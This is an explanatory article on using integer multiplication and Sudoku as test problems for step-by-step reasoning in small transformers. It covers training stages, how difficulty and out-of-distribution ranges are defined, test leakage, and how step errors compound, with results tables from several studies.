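# Multiplication and Sudoku as Test Problems for Step-by-Step Reasoning in Small Transformers

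## Why multiplication and Sudoku are used as test problems

Large language models often work through a hard question in writing before they answer. This process is hard to study in the large models themselves because their developers seldom disclose the training text, and few researchers can afford to train such a model many times, changing one thing each time. Some researchers therefore study much smaller networks of the same design. They train a network from scratch on a single algorithmic task, which is a problem with exact rules, so a program can generate and check examples. They then observe how the network breaks the problem into steps and where the steps go wrong.

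Integer multiplication and Sudoku are two popular test problems for step-by-step reasoning in small transformers. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (NeurIPS 2025), Yu, Xia and colleagues used both to test whether a network benefits from checking its own work. Their networks have about 1, 4 and 16 million parameters, while one version of Meta's Llama 3.2 has 90 billion.

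### What a transformer does and how it learns

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for every token that could come next. In a commercial chatbot, a token is usually a word or a piece of one. The networks of Yu and colleagues use only 128 tokens, consisting of single characters, some frequent formatting words, and special markers for the start and end of a step. To produce text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which are the numbers inside it that determine the probabilities. An operation called attention lets each position in the sequence use information from every earlier position.

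The network does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, so it may not be able to finish a long calculation before the first token of the answer. A chain of thought gets around this by having the model write intermediate results, each of which becomes input for the next. For 12 × 34, the chain might be 48, then 360, then the running sum 408. The small transformers of Yu and colleagues take only the current state as input at each step, such as a partly reduced product or a partly filled board, rather than the whole chain.

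Yu and colleagues trained their small networks in the same order of stages that developers of large models use. In pretraining, the network goes through text and adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Large models pretrain on a vast collection of writing, while the small ones used 32,000 worked multiplications or 36,000 worked Sudokus, making a billion predictions in all. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the network learns to imitate given responses to given inputs, in this case the right next step for each state. Yu and colleagues added a second round of SFT in which the network also learned to label a proposed step as correct or incorrect, which is called self-verification. In reinforcement learning (RL), the network produces its own solutions instead of imitating given ones. A program awards one point for a correct final answer and none otherwise, and an algorithm,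 usually GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem and makes the better ones more probable.

### The rules of the two tasks

Long multiplication, as schools teach it, reduces a product of long numbers to products of single digits. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the procedure out digit by digit. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, so that 12 has a₀ = 2 and a₁ = 1, and 34 has b₀ = 4 and b₁ = 3. For position k of the answer, add up all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k and call the sum sₖ. Then add the carry from the position to the right. The last digit of the total is the answer's digit cₖ, and whatever remains is the next carry rₖ:

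cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10, rₖ = ⌊(sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10⌋, with r₋₁ = 0.

For 12 × 34, s₀ is 2 × 4 = 8, so the last digit is 8 with nothing to carry. s₁ is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives 0 and a carry of 1. s₂ is 1 × 3 = 3, and the carry makes it 4, so the answer is 408. Each operation is easy, but a digit in the middle of a long product depends on many pairs of digits and, through the carries, on every column to its right.

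A Sudoku is a 9 × 9 grid with some digits already in place. The solver fills the remaining cells so that every row, every column and each of the nine 3 × 3 boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 exactly once. A proper puzzle has one solution. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) describes the usual way to solve one. The candidates for an empty cell are the digits that do not yet appear in its row, column or box. If a cell has only one candidate, that digit must go there (a "naked single"). If a digit fits in only one cell of some row, column or box, it must go in that cell (a "hidden single"). When neither rule applies, the solver picks a cell with few candidates, guesses, and returns to that point if the guess leads to a contradiction.

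### What makes such tasks useful

Multiplication and Sudoku are useful for research because the right answer and every right step towards it are easy to obtain. Neither task is of practical interest in itself. Any pocket calculator multiplies, and Palm, Paquet and Winther (2017) conceded in *Recurrent Relational Networks* that ordinary hand-written programs solve Sudokus perfectly in a fraction of a second.

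Researchers can also easily generate more problems. Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025), in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, used a generator that picks one of the roughly 6.7 × 10²¹ complete Sudoku boards at random and removes digits in random order, skipping any digit whose removal would allow a second solution. Their network never saw the same puzzle twice in training, so it could not succeed by remembering answers. Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, similarly explain that they chose synthetic puzzles because the researcher knows exactly what data the model has seen. This matters most for claims about out-of-distribution (OOD) problems, meaning those outside the range of difficulty in training, because a researcher must know the training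 range to identify them. When Yu and colleagues gave their hardest problems to commercial models for comparison, they had to add that those models might have seen such problems before.

Researchers can also control how difficult the problems are. Multiplication gets harder with longer numbers and Sudoku with more blank cells, so a researcher can train a model on one range of difficulty and test it on another. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) applies the same principle to large models, raising the difficulty settings of its tests until the leading models of early 2025 failed at problems that people find tedious but easy.

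The strongest reason, at least for research on self-checking, is that a program can judge each step as well as the answer. Researchers can therefore measure separately how often a model proposes a correct step and how often it misjudges one. This is much harder when models reason in ordinary language. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, studied self-correction in large models, also on arithmetic, and had to find where the models checked their work by searching the output for phrases such as "Let me recompute". The small transformers of Yu and colleagues instead mark each judgment with a label in a known place.

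Avoiding natural language also allows the networks to be very small. A model with a million parameters is too small to write sensible English, but it can process a string like 12 × 30 + 48. It is hard to find a task that such a model can learn and that still benefits from working in steps. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (Valle and Reid, 2026) uses a puzzle made only of nested brackets, which networks of about a million parameters solve by deleting brackets one group at a time.

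Small networks are cheap to train, so researchers can repeat experiments and get better evidence. Yu and colleagues needed about two days on one GPU (the type of chip on which neural networks usually run) for each task and model size. The longest step was often collecting the model's own attempts for the self-verification training, which took 8 to 12 hours; RL took 6 to 12 hours. Memory use never exceeded about 16 gigabytes, so a good home computer would be enough. For the supervised stages alone, they trained 30 models and ran 54 tests. Valle and Reid completed more than 1,700 training runs in little more than a day on a machine with several GPUs. Some of their networks went from total failure to perfect success depending on the random starting values and the random sample of training data, so a single run could have been misleading. By contrast, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith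 and Fate*, spent $50,000 on a single extended training of GPT-3 on multiplication and another $40,000 on a version with written steps, and could not afford to include their other tasks in that experiment.

The tasks are also hard enough to be informative. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 32.6% of multiplications right when the longer factor had six to eight digits, while DeepSeek-R1 got 77.0% and OpenAI's o3-mini 97.2%. On Sudokus with 36 to 53 blank cells, the same three models solved 2.8%, 4.4% and 52.8%, and with 54 to 62 blanks none of them solved any. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores don't show how well current systems would do. Whether findings from small models apply to large ones is a separate and harder question.

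### How the two tasks differ

Multiplication has a fixed procedure. A solver can work through the digits of either factor first, never reaches a dead end, and always gets the correct answer if it makes no arithmetic mistakes. The work also grows moderately with the lengths of the factors. Dziri and colleagues count a number of operations proportional to the product of the two lengths.

In Sudoku a solver can apply every rule correctly and still have to guess. The puzzle generalised to n × n grids is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Ordinary 9 × 9 puzzles often need little guessing, though. Giannoulis and colleagues found that the simple rules solve about 99.8% of their random boards after at most one well-chosen guess. Shah and colleagues removed guessing altogether by keeping only puzzles that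 seven standard strategies can solve. Whether a Sudoku experiment tests search therefore depends on which puzzles it includes.

Errors also behave differently. In the notation of Yu and colleagues, a correct step from the state 12 × 34 + 0 leads to 12 × 30 + 48, which has the same value. If the model writes 12 × 30 + 46 instead, nothing about the expression looks wrong, and the only way to find the error is to redo the calculation. The program Yu and colleagues use to label steps does this by comparing the value of the expression before and after each step. If the error goes undetected, the answer will be 406 instead of 408 even if every later step is correct.

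Anyone can see a second 7 in a Sudoku row without knowing how it got there. The labelling program therefore checks only whether a step has changed an existing digit and whether any row, column or box now contains a duplicate. A wrong guess can pass this check because it breaks no rule at first, and a cell runs out of candidates only some steps later. A mistake in Sudoku therefore tends to become apparent from the board eventually, which never happens with a mistake in multiplication. Yu and colleagues expected this difference to determine whether returning to an earlier state after several rejected steps helps a model, and the two tasks are well suited to testing that.

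### Earlier work, and what came of it

Research on arithmetic in transformers began with how numbers are written. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, found that a model could not learn to add five-digit numbers when a token such as "32" covered several digits. With a place-value marker beside each digit, the model added and subtracted numbers of up to 60 digits. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) extended this work to small networks, comparing plain sums with sums whose answer is written last digit first and with "scratchpads" that spell out each carry. The scratchpads greatly reduced the number of examples needed. Giving each digit its own token has since become common practice. A correct sum does not prove that a network adds the way people do. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), small transformers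 adding four numbers learned the leading digits of the answer before the final ones, whichever order they had to write them in.

Dziri and colleagues used multiplication to test general reasoning. They represented long multiplication as a graph whose nodes are the intermediate results, and measured difficulty by the graph's size and shape. ChatGPT and GPT-4 got 55% and 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right. GPT-3, after training on about 1.8 million multiplications, was nearly perfect on sizes it had trained on and failed on larger ones, with or without written steps. Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers match fragments of calculations in their training data, and that the weakness might be inherent.

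The early scores are out of date. By 2025 o3-mini got 96.4% of products right when the longer factor had nine or ten digits, though Bai and colleagues caution that some commercial models may call on a calculator. The diagnosis has also been challenged. Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers without error by showing it written steps and gradually removing them, while the same network trained directly on the answers stayed below 1%. That points to the training more than to a lack of capacity, at least for numbers of a fixed length. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) goes further and argues that multiplication was never hard. He laid out the products of all digit pairs on a grid, which does part of the work in advance. A network of 321 parameters that looks only at neighbouring cells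 learned the rest from numbers of up to 6 binary digits and stayed exact on numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits. Transformers given the same grid learned each single step perfectly but failed when they had to apply the steps in sequence, which suggests that a transformer's failure may not reflect the difficulty of the task.

Neural networks were solving Sudoku before chains of thought attracted interest. Palm and colleagues built a network in which each of the 81 cells exchanged messages with the others in its row, column and box. After 64 rounds, it solved 96.6% of puzzles with only 17 digits given. *Matrix Shuffle-Exchange Networks for Hard 2D Tasks* (2020) reports that a 2018 convolutional network, a type used for images, solved 70% of easier puzzles. These networks had special architectures and filled in the whole board at once. In 2024, Shah and colleagues showed that an ordinary transformer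 predicting one token at a time could do nearly as well if it learned from a sensible order of moves. It solved 94.21% of their selected puzzles, but only 7.2% when it had to fill the cells from top left to bottom right. Giannoulis and colleagues then taught a 42-million-parameter transformer of the same type to guess and backtrack, and it solved 99% of random boards.

On a much harder collection known as Sudoku-Extreme, the two-layer network of *Less is More* (2025) solved 87.4% of puzzles. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) solved 99.999% of 422,786 puzzles with a network of 800,000 parameters. Their network repeatedly crosses out candidates on a grid and guesses when it gets stuck, without writing its reasoning as a sequence of tokens. Solving Sudoku is therefore no longer an open problem for small networks, but researchers still use it to study written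 reasoning because they can check each move a model writes and see what it gets wrong.

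## How easy, hard and out-of-distribution problems are defined

Yu and colleagues divide the problems of each task into three ranges, two in-distribution (ID) and one out-of-distribution (OOD). For multiplication they count the digits of the larger number. Problems with one to five digits are "ID Easy", those with six to eight are "ID Hard", and those with nine or ten are "OOD Hard". For Sudoku they count blank cells, with 9 to 35 in the easy range, 36 to 53 in the hard range and 54 to 62 in the OOD range. Training uses only the two ID ranges.

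OOD problems in this scheme are both harder than the training problems and different from them. A problem can have one of these properties without the other, and other studies divide problems differently. Zhao and colleagues, who fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model, changed the shape of the product. Wei changed the number of binary digits. Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues changed the size of the Sudoku grid in *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026). Kim and No kept the length of an addition fixed and varied how far a carry has to travel in *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026). Nam, Abdool and colleagues withheld certain rows, directions or digits of a 6 × 6 Sudoku in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Algorithmic Reasoning Through Curriculum Learning* (2022). *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of puzzles rated for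 difficulty by the number of guesses a solver program needs.

| Study | Measure | Training problems | Test problems outside the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Digits of the larger factor | 1–8 | 9–10 |
| Yu and colleagues | Blank cells in a 9 × 9 Sudoku | 9–53 | 54–62 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Shape of the product | 4 × 5 and 5 × 4 digits | 3 × 3 to 3 × 9 digits |
| Wei | Length in bits | 2–6 | 16–4,096 |
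| Kim and No | Length of the carry chain in 32-digit sums | 20,000 random sums | Chains of at least 4, 12, 20, 24 or 28 columns |
| Freinschlag and colleagues | Size of the Sudoku grid | 9 × 9 | 4 × 4, 16 × 16 and 25 × 25 |
| *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* | Guesses by a solver | 1,000 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme | 422,786 other puzzles from the same collection |
| Nam and colleagues | Type of reasoning in a 6 × 6 Sudoku | 4 of 6 rows, or no column-wise problems, or 4 of 6 digits | The rows, columns or digits left out |

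### What the length of a multiplication captures

The digit count of the larger factor limits how long the numbers in a calculation can get, but it doesn't reflect the length of the other factor. By this measure, 7 × 1,234,567,890 is an OOD problem even though it takes only ten single-digit products, while a product of two eight-digit numbers takes 64 and is within the training range.

Whether a problem counts as OOD depends heavily on the measure, as the test by Zhao and colleagues shows. They trained on 20,000 products of a four-digit and a five-digit number, which take 20 digit products each, and labelled all seven of their test sizes OOD. Four of these sizes take less work than the training problems, because 3 × 3, 3 × 4, 3 × 5 and 3 × 6 need 9, 12, 15 and 18 digit products. Under the rule of Yu and colleagues, the first three would count as in-distribution, since neither factor has more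 than five digits. The results give that rule some support. One model, trained on worked solutions that included corrections, fell from 94% on 3 × 5 to 49% on 3 × 6. For that model, the length of the longer factor apparently mattered more than the amount of calculation.

Lengthening a factor from eight to ten digits adds less than one step on average. In the worked solutions of Yu and colleagues, each step picks a digit from 1 to 9 in one factor, multiplies the other factor by it, and sets every occurrence of that digit to zero. Clearing a factor therefore takes at most nine steps, however long it is. A random eight-digit number contains about 5.2 different non-zero digits on average, and a random ten-digit number about 5.9. Each step gets larger, though, because the network has to multiply a ten-digit number by a single digit and add the result to a running sum of up to 20 digits. The running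 sums in training never exceed 16 digits.

Problems of the same length can also differ in difficulty. When two numbers are added, a column whose digits sum to nine passes on whatever carry reaches it. In a chain of such columns, the digit at the far end depends on a carry from many columns away. Kim and No trained a network of 350,000 parameters on random 32-digit sums. With random digits, the chance that a given stretch of w columns forms a chain is 10⁻ʷ. About 50 of the 20,000 training sums would then contain a chain of four or more columns, and almost certainly none would contain a chain of twelve. One version of the network got 99.9% of ordinary sums right but only 2.6% of those with a chain of at least 28 columns. By length, all of these sums are in-distribution. Products have carries too, so a test on random products may not reveal the same kind of failure.

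### Why blank cells are a weak guide to Sudoku difficulty

The number of blanks measures how many entries a solver has to make, not how hard each one is to find. The preview of Sudoku-Extreme on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models, begins with three puzzles that each have 26 given digits and 55 blanks. The solver program needed 18, 95 and 27 guesses to solve them. Yu and colleagues would put all three in the same range.

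Puzzles with more blanks can also be easier than puzzles with fewer. A Sudoku needs at least 17 given digits to have a single solution, so it can have at most 64 blanks. *Heuristic Reasoning on Graph and Game Complexity of Sudoku* (2009) called puzzles with 17 givens the most difficult, but found that a single reduction rule solved 70.5% of the 10,000 it tested. The three million puzzles in a collection on OpenML, a public dataset repository, have 50 to 62 blanks each. All of them would fall in the upper part of Yu and colleagues' hard range or in their OOD range, but according to the collection's description, a beginner can easily solve some of them.

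Knowing which cells are blank doesn't help much in judging difficulty either. *Toward a Universal Characterization of Sudoku Puzzle Difficulty* (2025) examined 300 puzzles from Extreme Sudoku, which is unrelated to Sudoku-Extreme. In 36 of them, the given cells were in the same positions and only their digits differed, yet these puzzles spanned all five difficulty levels. Some of that spread may come from poor labelling, since the source assigned the levels itself.

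The number of blanks also doesn't determine whether a puzzle has only one solution. Erasing every 1 and every 2 from a complete board leaves only 18 blanks, but the puzzle has more than one solution because the 1s and 2s can be swapped. The generator of Giannoulis and colleagues avoids this by checking for a second solution each time it removes a digit. Yu and colleagues don't mention such a check when describing their data. If some of their puzzles have several solutions and their answer checker accepts any valid board, a puzzle with 60 blanks could be easier than its blank count suggests, because more than one answer would be accepted.

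### Rating puzzles by the work of a solver

Sudoku-Extreme was created because earlier collections were too easy. According to *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, elementary techniques solve every puzzle in the dataset that researchers used most. Sudoku-Extreme combines such easy puzzles with 3,104,157 harder ones from lists that Sudoku enthusiasts had compiled. Its difficulty ratings come from tdoku, a fast solver that uses logic to avoid guessing where it can. A puzzle's rating is the number of guesses tdoku has to take back. The mean rating is 22, compared with 0.45 for *Sudoku-Bench* (2025), a set of handmade puzzles.

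The company Sapient AI publishes the full collection of about 4.25 million puzzles, with 3,831,994 for training and 422,786 for testing, but the usual experiment trains on only 1,000. Papers train on different versions of Sudoku-Extreme, so their scores are hard to compare. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes training on 1,000 puzzles plus 1,000 variants of each, or 1,001,000 in all, and testing on the first 500 test puzzles. Kim and No trained on about 570,000 puzzles and kept fewer of those with high ratings. Davis and colleagues used 1,000 puzzles in their main experiment and the whole training set in another.

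The number of guesses reflects a Sudoku's difficulty better than the number of blanks, but it depends on the solver. The example solutions of Yu and colleagues fill only cells with a single remaining candidate and guess when there is no such cell, so they may guess on puzzles that a solver with more rules finishes by deduction. The number also depends on luck, since the same solver may guess right at once or go through several wrong branches first. The ratings on OpenML are therefore averages over ten attempts.

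The puzzles that are hard for networks may also differ from those that are hard for solvers. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) compared a network's accuracy with the Sudoku-Extreme ratings and found that the network solved some extremely difficult puzzles but failed on some easier ones. Sudoku-Extreme also includes easy puzzles. Kim and No tested their networks on 1,000 puzzles with a rating of 0, which tdoku solved without taking back a guess.

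Kim and No added a measure that describes the kind of reasoning instead of the amount. They assign each blank cell a level from 0 to 4 according to the technique that settles it:

- Level 0 covers the naked and hidden singles described earlier.
- Levels 1 and 2 cover rules that eliminate candidates by comparing groups of cells.
- Level 3 covers chains of "if this cell is 4, then that one must be 7".
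- Level 4 covers cells that none of these techniques settles, so the solver has to search.

One hard test group contains only puzzles in which at least 95% of the blank cells are at level 4. This measure still depends on which techniques the solver knows, but it shows both the kind and the amount of reasoning a puzzle requires.

### When a problem returns to the trained range

Yu and colleagues' OOD ranges are quite different because of how their networks work, even though each range begins just above the largest training problems. This is an inference from the step rules, not a result that Yu and colleagues report.

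A Sudoku with 56 blanks has three more than any training puzzle, so three correct entries bring it down to the training maximum of 53. This may take a single step, because one step can fill several cells. The network's only input is the current board, so from then on its input is within the trained range. A puzzle with 62 blanks reaches this point after nine correct entries.

Filling in cells does not fully return a puzzle to the trained range, though. If one of the first entries is wrong, the board has the right number of blanks but may have no solution. A partly filled board may also be harder than a fresh puzzle with 53 blanks, because the solver fills the easy cells first. The network also has the least information in the opening steps, so it may fail there even if it spends few steps outside the trained range.

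The problem 4,826,173,905 × 7,318,264,059 has two ten-digit factors. If the network clears the second factor digit by digit, the first keeps its ten digits until the end. Clearing digits inside the first factor turns them into zeros, so that factor stays just as long unless its leading digits are cleared. Even if the network clears the leading digits of both factors early, it still has to handle a number longer than any in training, because every correct step preserves the value of the whole expression, here about 3.5 × 10¹⁹. Once both factors have eight digits or fewer, their product is below 10¹⁶, so nearly all of the value must be in the running sum, which then has 20 digits. Every state therefore contains either a factor with more than eight digits or a running sum with more than 16, and no training problem contains either.

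The difference is smaller when one factor is short. For 7 × 1,234,567,890, the network can clear the 7 in one step, and the running sum of ten digits is well within the trained range. But with two long factors the network has to extrapolate at every step, whereas in Sudoku it does so only at the start, so the small networks' best OOD scores, 14.4% on Sudoku and 9.4% on multiplication, measure different things.

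### Longer problems and new methods

A test problem can be longer than the training problems, needing more steps of a familiar kind, or it can need a method that training never included. Wei's test differs from training almost entirely in length, since the same local rule applies at 6 bits and at 4,096, just with more repetitions.

Davis and colleagues used a similar split for "snowflake Sudoku", whose puzzles are made of hexagons of six cells each. They included only puzzles that naked and hidden singles alone cannot solve, so that larger puzzles were not simply easier ones with more cells. Accuracy was 99.4% when they trained on six to eight hexagons and tested on nine or ten, but 77.2% when they trained on four to six and tested on seven to ten. This suggests that the difficulty of such a split can depend on where the training range ends.

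Changing the grid size in ordinary Sudoku changes several things at once. Freinschlag and colleagues tested networks trained on 9 × 9 puzzles on 288 puzzles of size 4 × 4, 216 of size 16 × 16 and 42 of size 25 × 25. The larger grids have more cells and also use symbols beyond 9, which two earlier types of network could not take as input at all. The 25 × 25 set is also selective, because it contains only the 42 puzzles out of 100 that a conventional solver managed to solve. The 4 × 4 grids need no new symbols and are easy for people, but they were still out-of-distribution for the same two types of network, which solved none of them despite solving most 9 × 9 puzzles.

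Nam and colleagues kept difficulty the same in training and out-of-distribution problems. Their three-layer transformer received a 6 × 6 grid, a cell, a digit and a row, column or box, and had to determine whether the hidden-single rule places that digit in that cell. In one condition the training cells lay in only four of the six rows, in another the training set contained no problems about columns, and in a third it used only four of the six digits. Because Sudoku is symmetric, the problems left out are exactly as hard as those in training, so a solver that has learned the rule itself should do equally well on both.

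The network did best when it also trained on two simpler tasks that covered all rows, columns and digits. It then did well on the rows and columns left out of the hidden-single training problems, but stayed near chance on the digits left out. The test problems were therefore new only in how they combined familiar rows, columns and digits.

At the other extreme, *Sudoku-Bench* consists of Sudoku variants, including one in which the normal rules apply but every clue is wrong. A solver has to work out a new approach before it can fill in a cell. The leading language models of May 2025 solved fewer than 15% of these puzzles without help, even though the average of 0.45 guesses suggests an easy set. The number of guesses evidently does not measure how hard it is to understand a new rule.

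### Keeping test problems out of training

Splitting problems by range keeps the longer test problems out of the training set, since a training set that stops at eight digits can't contain a ten-digit problem. Within the trained range, researchers have to check for repeats or rely on random sampling, which works only if there are enough different problems. There are 100 products of two one-digit numbers and 9,900 in which the larger number has two digits, but almost a trillion in which it has six. If the 32,000 training examples of Yu and colleagues were spread evenly over the eight lengths, they would include nearly every one-digit product and about a third of the two-digit ones. Yu and colleagues do not mention removing repeats, so part of the score on easy multiplication may come from memorization. Repeats can hardly affect the score on hard multiplication. In Wei's experiment, there are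 only 4,096 pairs of numbers with up to six bits, and training drew millions of examples, so only the tests on longer numbers are informative.

Leakage is less obvious in Sudoku, because relabelling the digits, or rotating or reflecting the board, gives a puzzle that looks different but has the same logical structure. These changes alone can turn one puzzle into up to 2.9 million versions, and comparing puzzles digit by digit would not identify them as copies. Converting every puzzle to a standard form before comparing them is safer. Researchers also need to separate training and test puzzles before creating variants, so that no variant of a test puzzle ends up in training. The variants are still useful in training. When Davis and colleagues used 1,000 puzzles without variants in training or testing, their network memorised the puzzles and solved only 31.6% of the test set.

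If a model has already trained on general text, a split can keep the test problems out of only its later training data. Zhao and colleagues started from a model that got 74% of 3 × 3 products right before they trained it, so "OOD" in their study means outside their 20,000 examples, not outside everything the model had learned from.

Test problems can also influence a result even when they aren't used for training. Davis and colleagues trained their networks on both mazes and Sudokus. For the mazes, they reported the version of each network that did best on the test set, which tends to give higher scores than fresh mazes would. For Sudoku, they instead used the training puzzles to tune the threshold for detecting a contradiction.

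## Solving a problem one written step at a time

How well a small network does on any of these ranges depends heavily on how it writes out its work. *Show Your Work* (2021) introduced the term "scratchpad" for written intermediate steps, and described language models that learned to write out procedures such as long addition. Writing a digit gives the network an intermediate result to use as input, and also makes it settle on a definite value, which helps keep small internal inaccuracies from building up.

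### States, steps and transitions

Yu and colleagues describe a solution as a chain of states. At each point the network π receives the current state Sₜ and proposes a step Rₜ₊₁, and a fixed rule T turns the two into the next state:

Rₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | Sₜ), Sₜ₊₁ = T(Sₜ, Rₜ₊₁).

The sign "~" means that a program draws the step from the probabilities the network gives. The first state is the problem itself, and the chain ends when a step contains the answer. Yu and colleagues call this a Markov thought process because the next state depends only on the present one.

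In multiplication, every state has the form x × y + z, and z starts at zero. The network picks a digit in one factor, sets it to zero, and adds that digit's share of the product to z. For 27 × 34 this takes two steps and a final line:

1. The first state is 27 × 34 + 0. The network picks the 3 in 34, which stands for 30. Since 27 × 30 = 810, the next state is 27 × 4 + 810.
2. The network picks the 4. Since 27 × 4 = 108 and 810 + 108 = 918, the next state is 27 × 0 + 918.
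3. One factor is now zero, so the network gives the answer, 918.

Each step contains several small calculations. In the first step, the network multiplies 27 by 3 to get 81, shifts the result one place to the left, and adds it to the running sum. For 27 × 33, the network handles both 3s in one step, adding 81 and 810 to get the answer, 891.

In Sudoku, the state is the board, with a zero for each blank cell. The network first lists the digits already present in each row, column and box. Suppose a blank cell's row contains 1, 2, 5 and 9, its column 3, 4 and 9, and its box 2, 6 and 8. Only 7 is left, so the network writes 7 in the cell. In the same step, it fills every other cell that has only one candidate. A cell that could hold 3 or 8 stays blank until another entry rules one of them out. If every blank cell has at least two candidates, the network guesses a digit for one of the cells with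 the fewest candidates. The updated board is the next state.

An ordinary program writes the example solutions that the network learns from. When the network solves a problem on its own, it writes the whole next state as part of each step, and the rule T only copies that state into the next input. The network therefore does any arithmetic or Sudoku logic itself.

### What the network sees before each step

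Yu and colleagues compared this design with two alternatives. One gives the answer directly. The other writes the same kind of steps but at each step takes as input the problem and every earlier step, as an ordinary chatbot does. The table shows the percentage of problems solved after supervised fine-tuning, before any training in self-checking.

| Problems | Parameters | Direct answer | Steps, full history | Steps, compact state |
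|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, easy | 1M | 21.8 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| | 4M | 15.6 | 17.2 | 92.0 |
| | 16M | 15.1 | 59.2 | 99.2 |
| Multiplication, hard | 1M | 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| | 4M | 1.7 | 1.9 | 37.3 |
| | 16M | 1.6 | 9.6 | 65.9 |
| Sudoku, easy | 1M | 2.8 | 0 | 1.4 |
| | 4M | 13.0 | 3.9 | 52.2 |
| | 16M | 35.8 | 15.9 | 95.7 |
| Sudoku, hard | 1M | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 4M | 0.1 | 0 | 3.3 |
| | 16M | 0.4 | 0 | 48.8 |

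The largest network shows the effect most clearly. On easy multiplication, writing steps raised its accuracy from 15.1% to 59.2%, and hiding the earlier steps raised it to 99.2%. On hard multiplication, the three scores were 1.6%, 9.6% and 65.9%. Larger networks were no better at multiplying without written steps. Without them, all three networks scored between 15% and 22% on the easy range, which is about what a network would score if it got only the one-digit products right, assuming the test covers the five lengths evenly.

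The smallest network gained almost nothing from the compact state. A million parameters may still be enough, because a network of that size reached 95.8% on easy multiplication after it also learned to label steps as right or wrong.

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained a network of 4.8 million parameters to multiply two four-digit numbers. With written steps, the network reached 100% accuracy after 13,000 training steps, while three runs without them ended at 78%, 80% and 89%. Accuracy without written steps was much higher here than in the experiments of Yu and colleagues, probably because this network trained on a million problems of one fixed length instead of 32,000 of mixed lengths.

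A compact state probably helps a small network by giving it less to search through. The full history of 27 × 34 contains the running sums 0, 810 and 918, and the network has to use the last one. In Sudoku, each step adds another 81-cell board that looks much like the one before, which may be why a full history did worse than direct answers on easy puzzles at every size.

The compact state also makes the fifth step look like the first, so the network needs to learn only one operation. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) tested this idea, which they called an "inductive scratchpad", in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* Their network had to decide whether two marked points in a 24-point graph lay on the same loop, writing down each point it passed along the way. The path was always six points long in training and twelve in testing. When the network could see the full history, it was perfect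 on the training length but failed on the longer one, apparently because it had also learned the number of steps. When it saw only the question and the latest point, it managed the longer path too. With the same method, a network trained on 10-digit addition could add 18-digit numbers, and one trained on 4 digits could add 26-digit numbers when the numbers were written in a less natural way.

Yu and colleagues saw no such extension. With compact states, their largest network got 2.5% of products right when the longer factor had nine or ten digits. The results may differ because each step in the addition experiments handled one digit, so longer numbers only meant more steps of the same size, while the steps in the multiplication format get bigger as the numbers get longer.

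The compact state in multiplication also leaves out more than Abbe and colleagues' version, because it drops the original question. The state 27 × 4 + 810 does not include the 34, so a wrong running sum goes unnoticed in later steps.

Large models can also work from a shortened history. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters derived from DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in chunks and carried over only a state half the length of a chunk. They could do this without retraining when the chunks were 4,000 or 8,000 tokens long, but with 2,000-token chunks they almost never finished within the total budget. Shortening the history is riskier in ordinary language, where it is less clear which parts of the text the next step will need.

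### How step errors compound

Let the step accuracy μ be the chance that a proposed step is correct when the current state can still lead to the right answer. If a problem needs n steps and the network never goes back, every step has to be right, so Yu and colleagues give the chance of a correct answer as

accuracy = μⁿ.

At a step accuracy of 99%, a network gets ten steps in a row right 90% of the time and fifty in a row right 61% of the time. At 90%, it gets ten in a row right only 35% of the time. A network that catches some of its wrong steps and tries again can do better than these figures, even if its checking is unreliable.

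The formula is a simplification because it treats all steps as equally hard. After learning to label steps, the 16-million-parameter multiplication network had a step accuracy of 99.7% on easy problems and 80.0% on hard ones. At 80% per step, the formula gives a final accuracy of 33% for five steps and 51% for three. The network solved 65.9% of the hard problems without using its checks. Its mistakes were probably concentrated in the hardest problems, with few errors in many of the others. The formula shows how accuracy falls as solutions get longer, but it doesn't predict the score very well from an average step accuracy.

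Splitting one step into two makes each half easier but gives the network two chances to go wrong. If the undivided step is right 80% of the time, each half has to be right more than 89% of the time for the split to improve accuracy.

### How much to put into one step

A step is useful if the network can finish it in the fixed amount of computation it does for each token. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes a scratchpad as a way to "unroll" a loop, replacing one prediction that needs n operations with n predictions that need one each. Its example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s. The network writes down the position of each 1, with a plus or minus sign to show whether the count so far is even or odd. Another scratchpad in the same study did worse than no scratchpad, even when only the final answer was scored.

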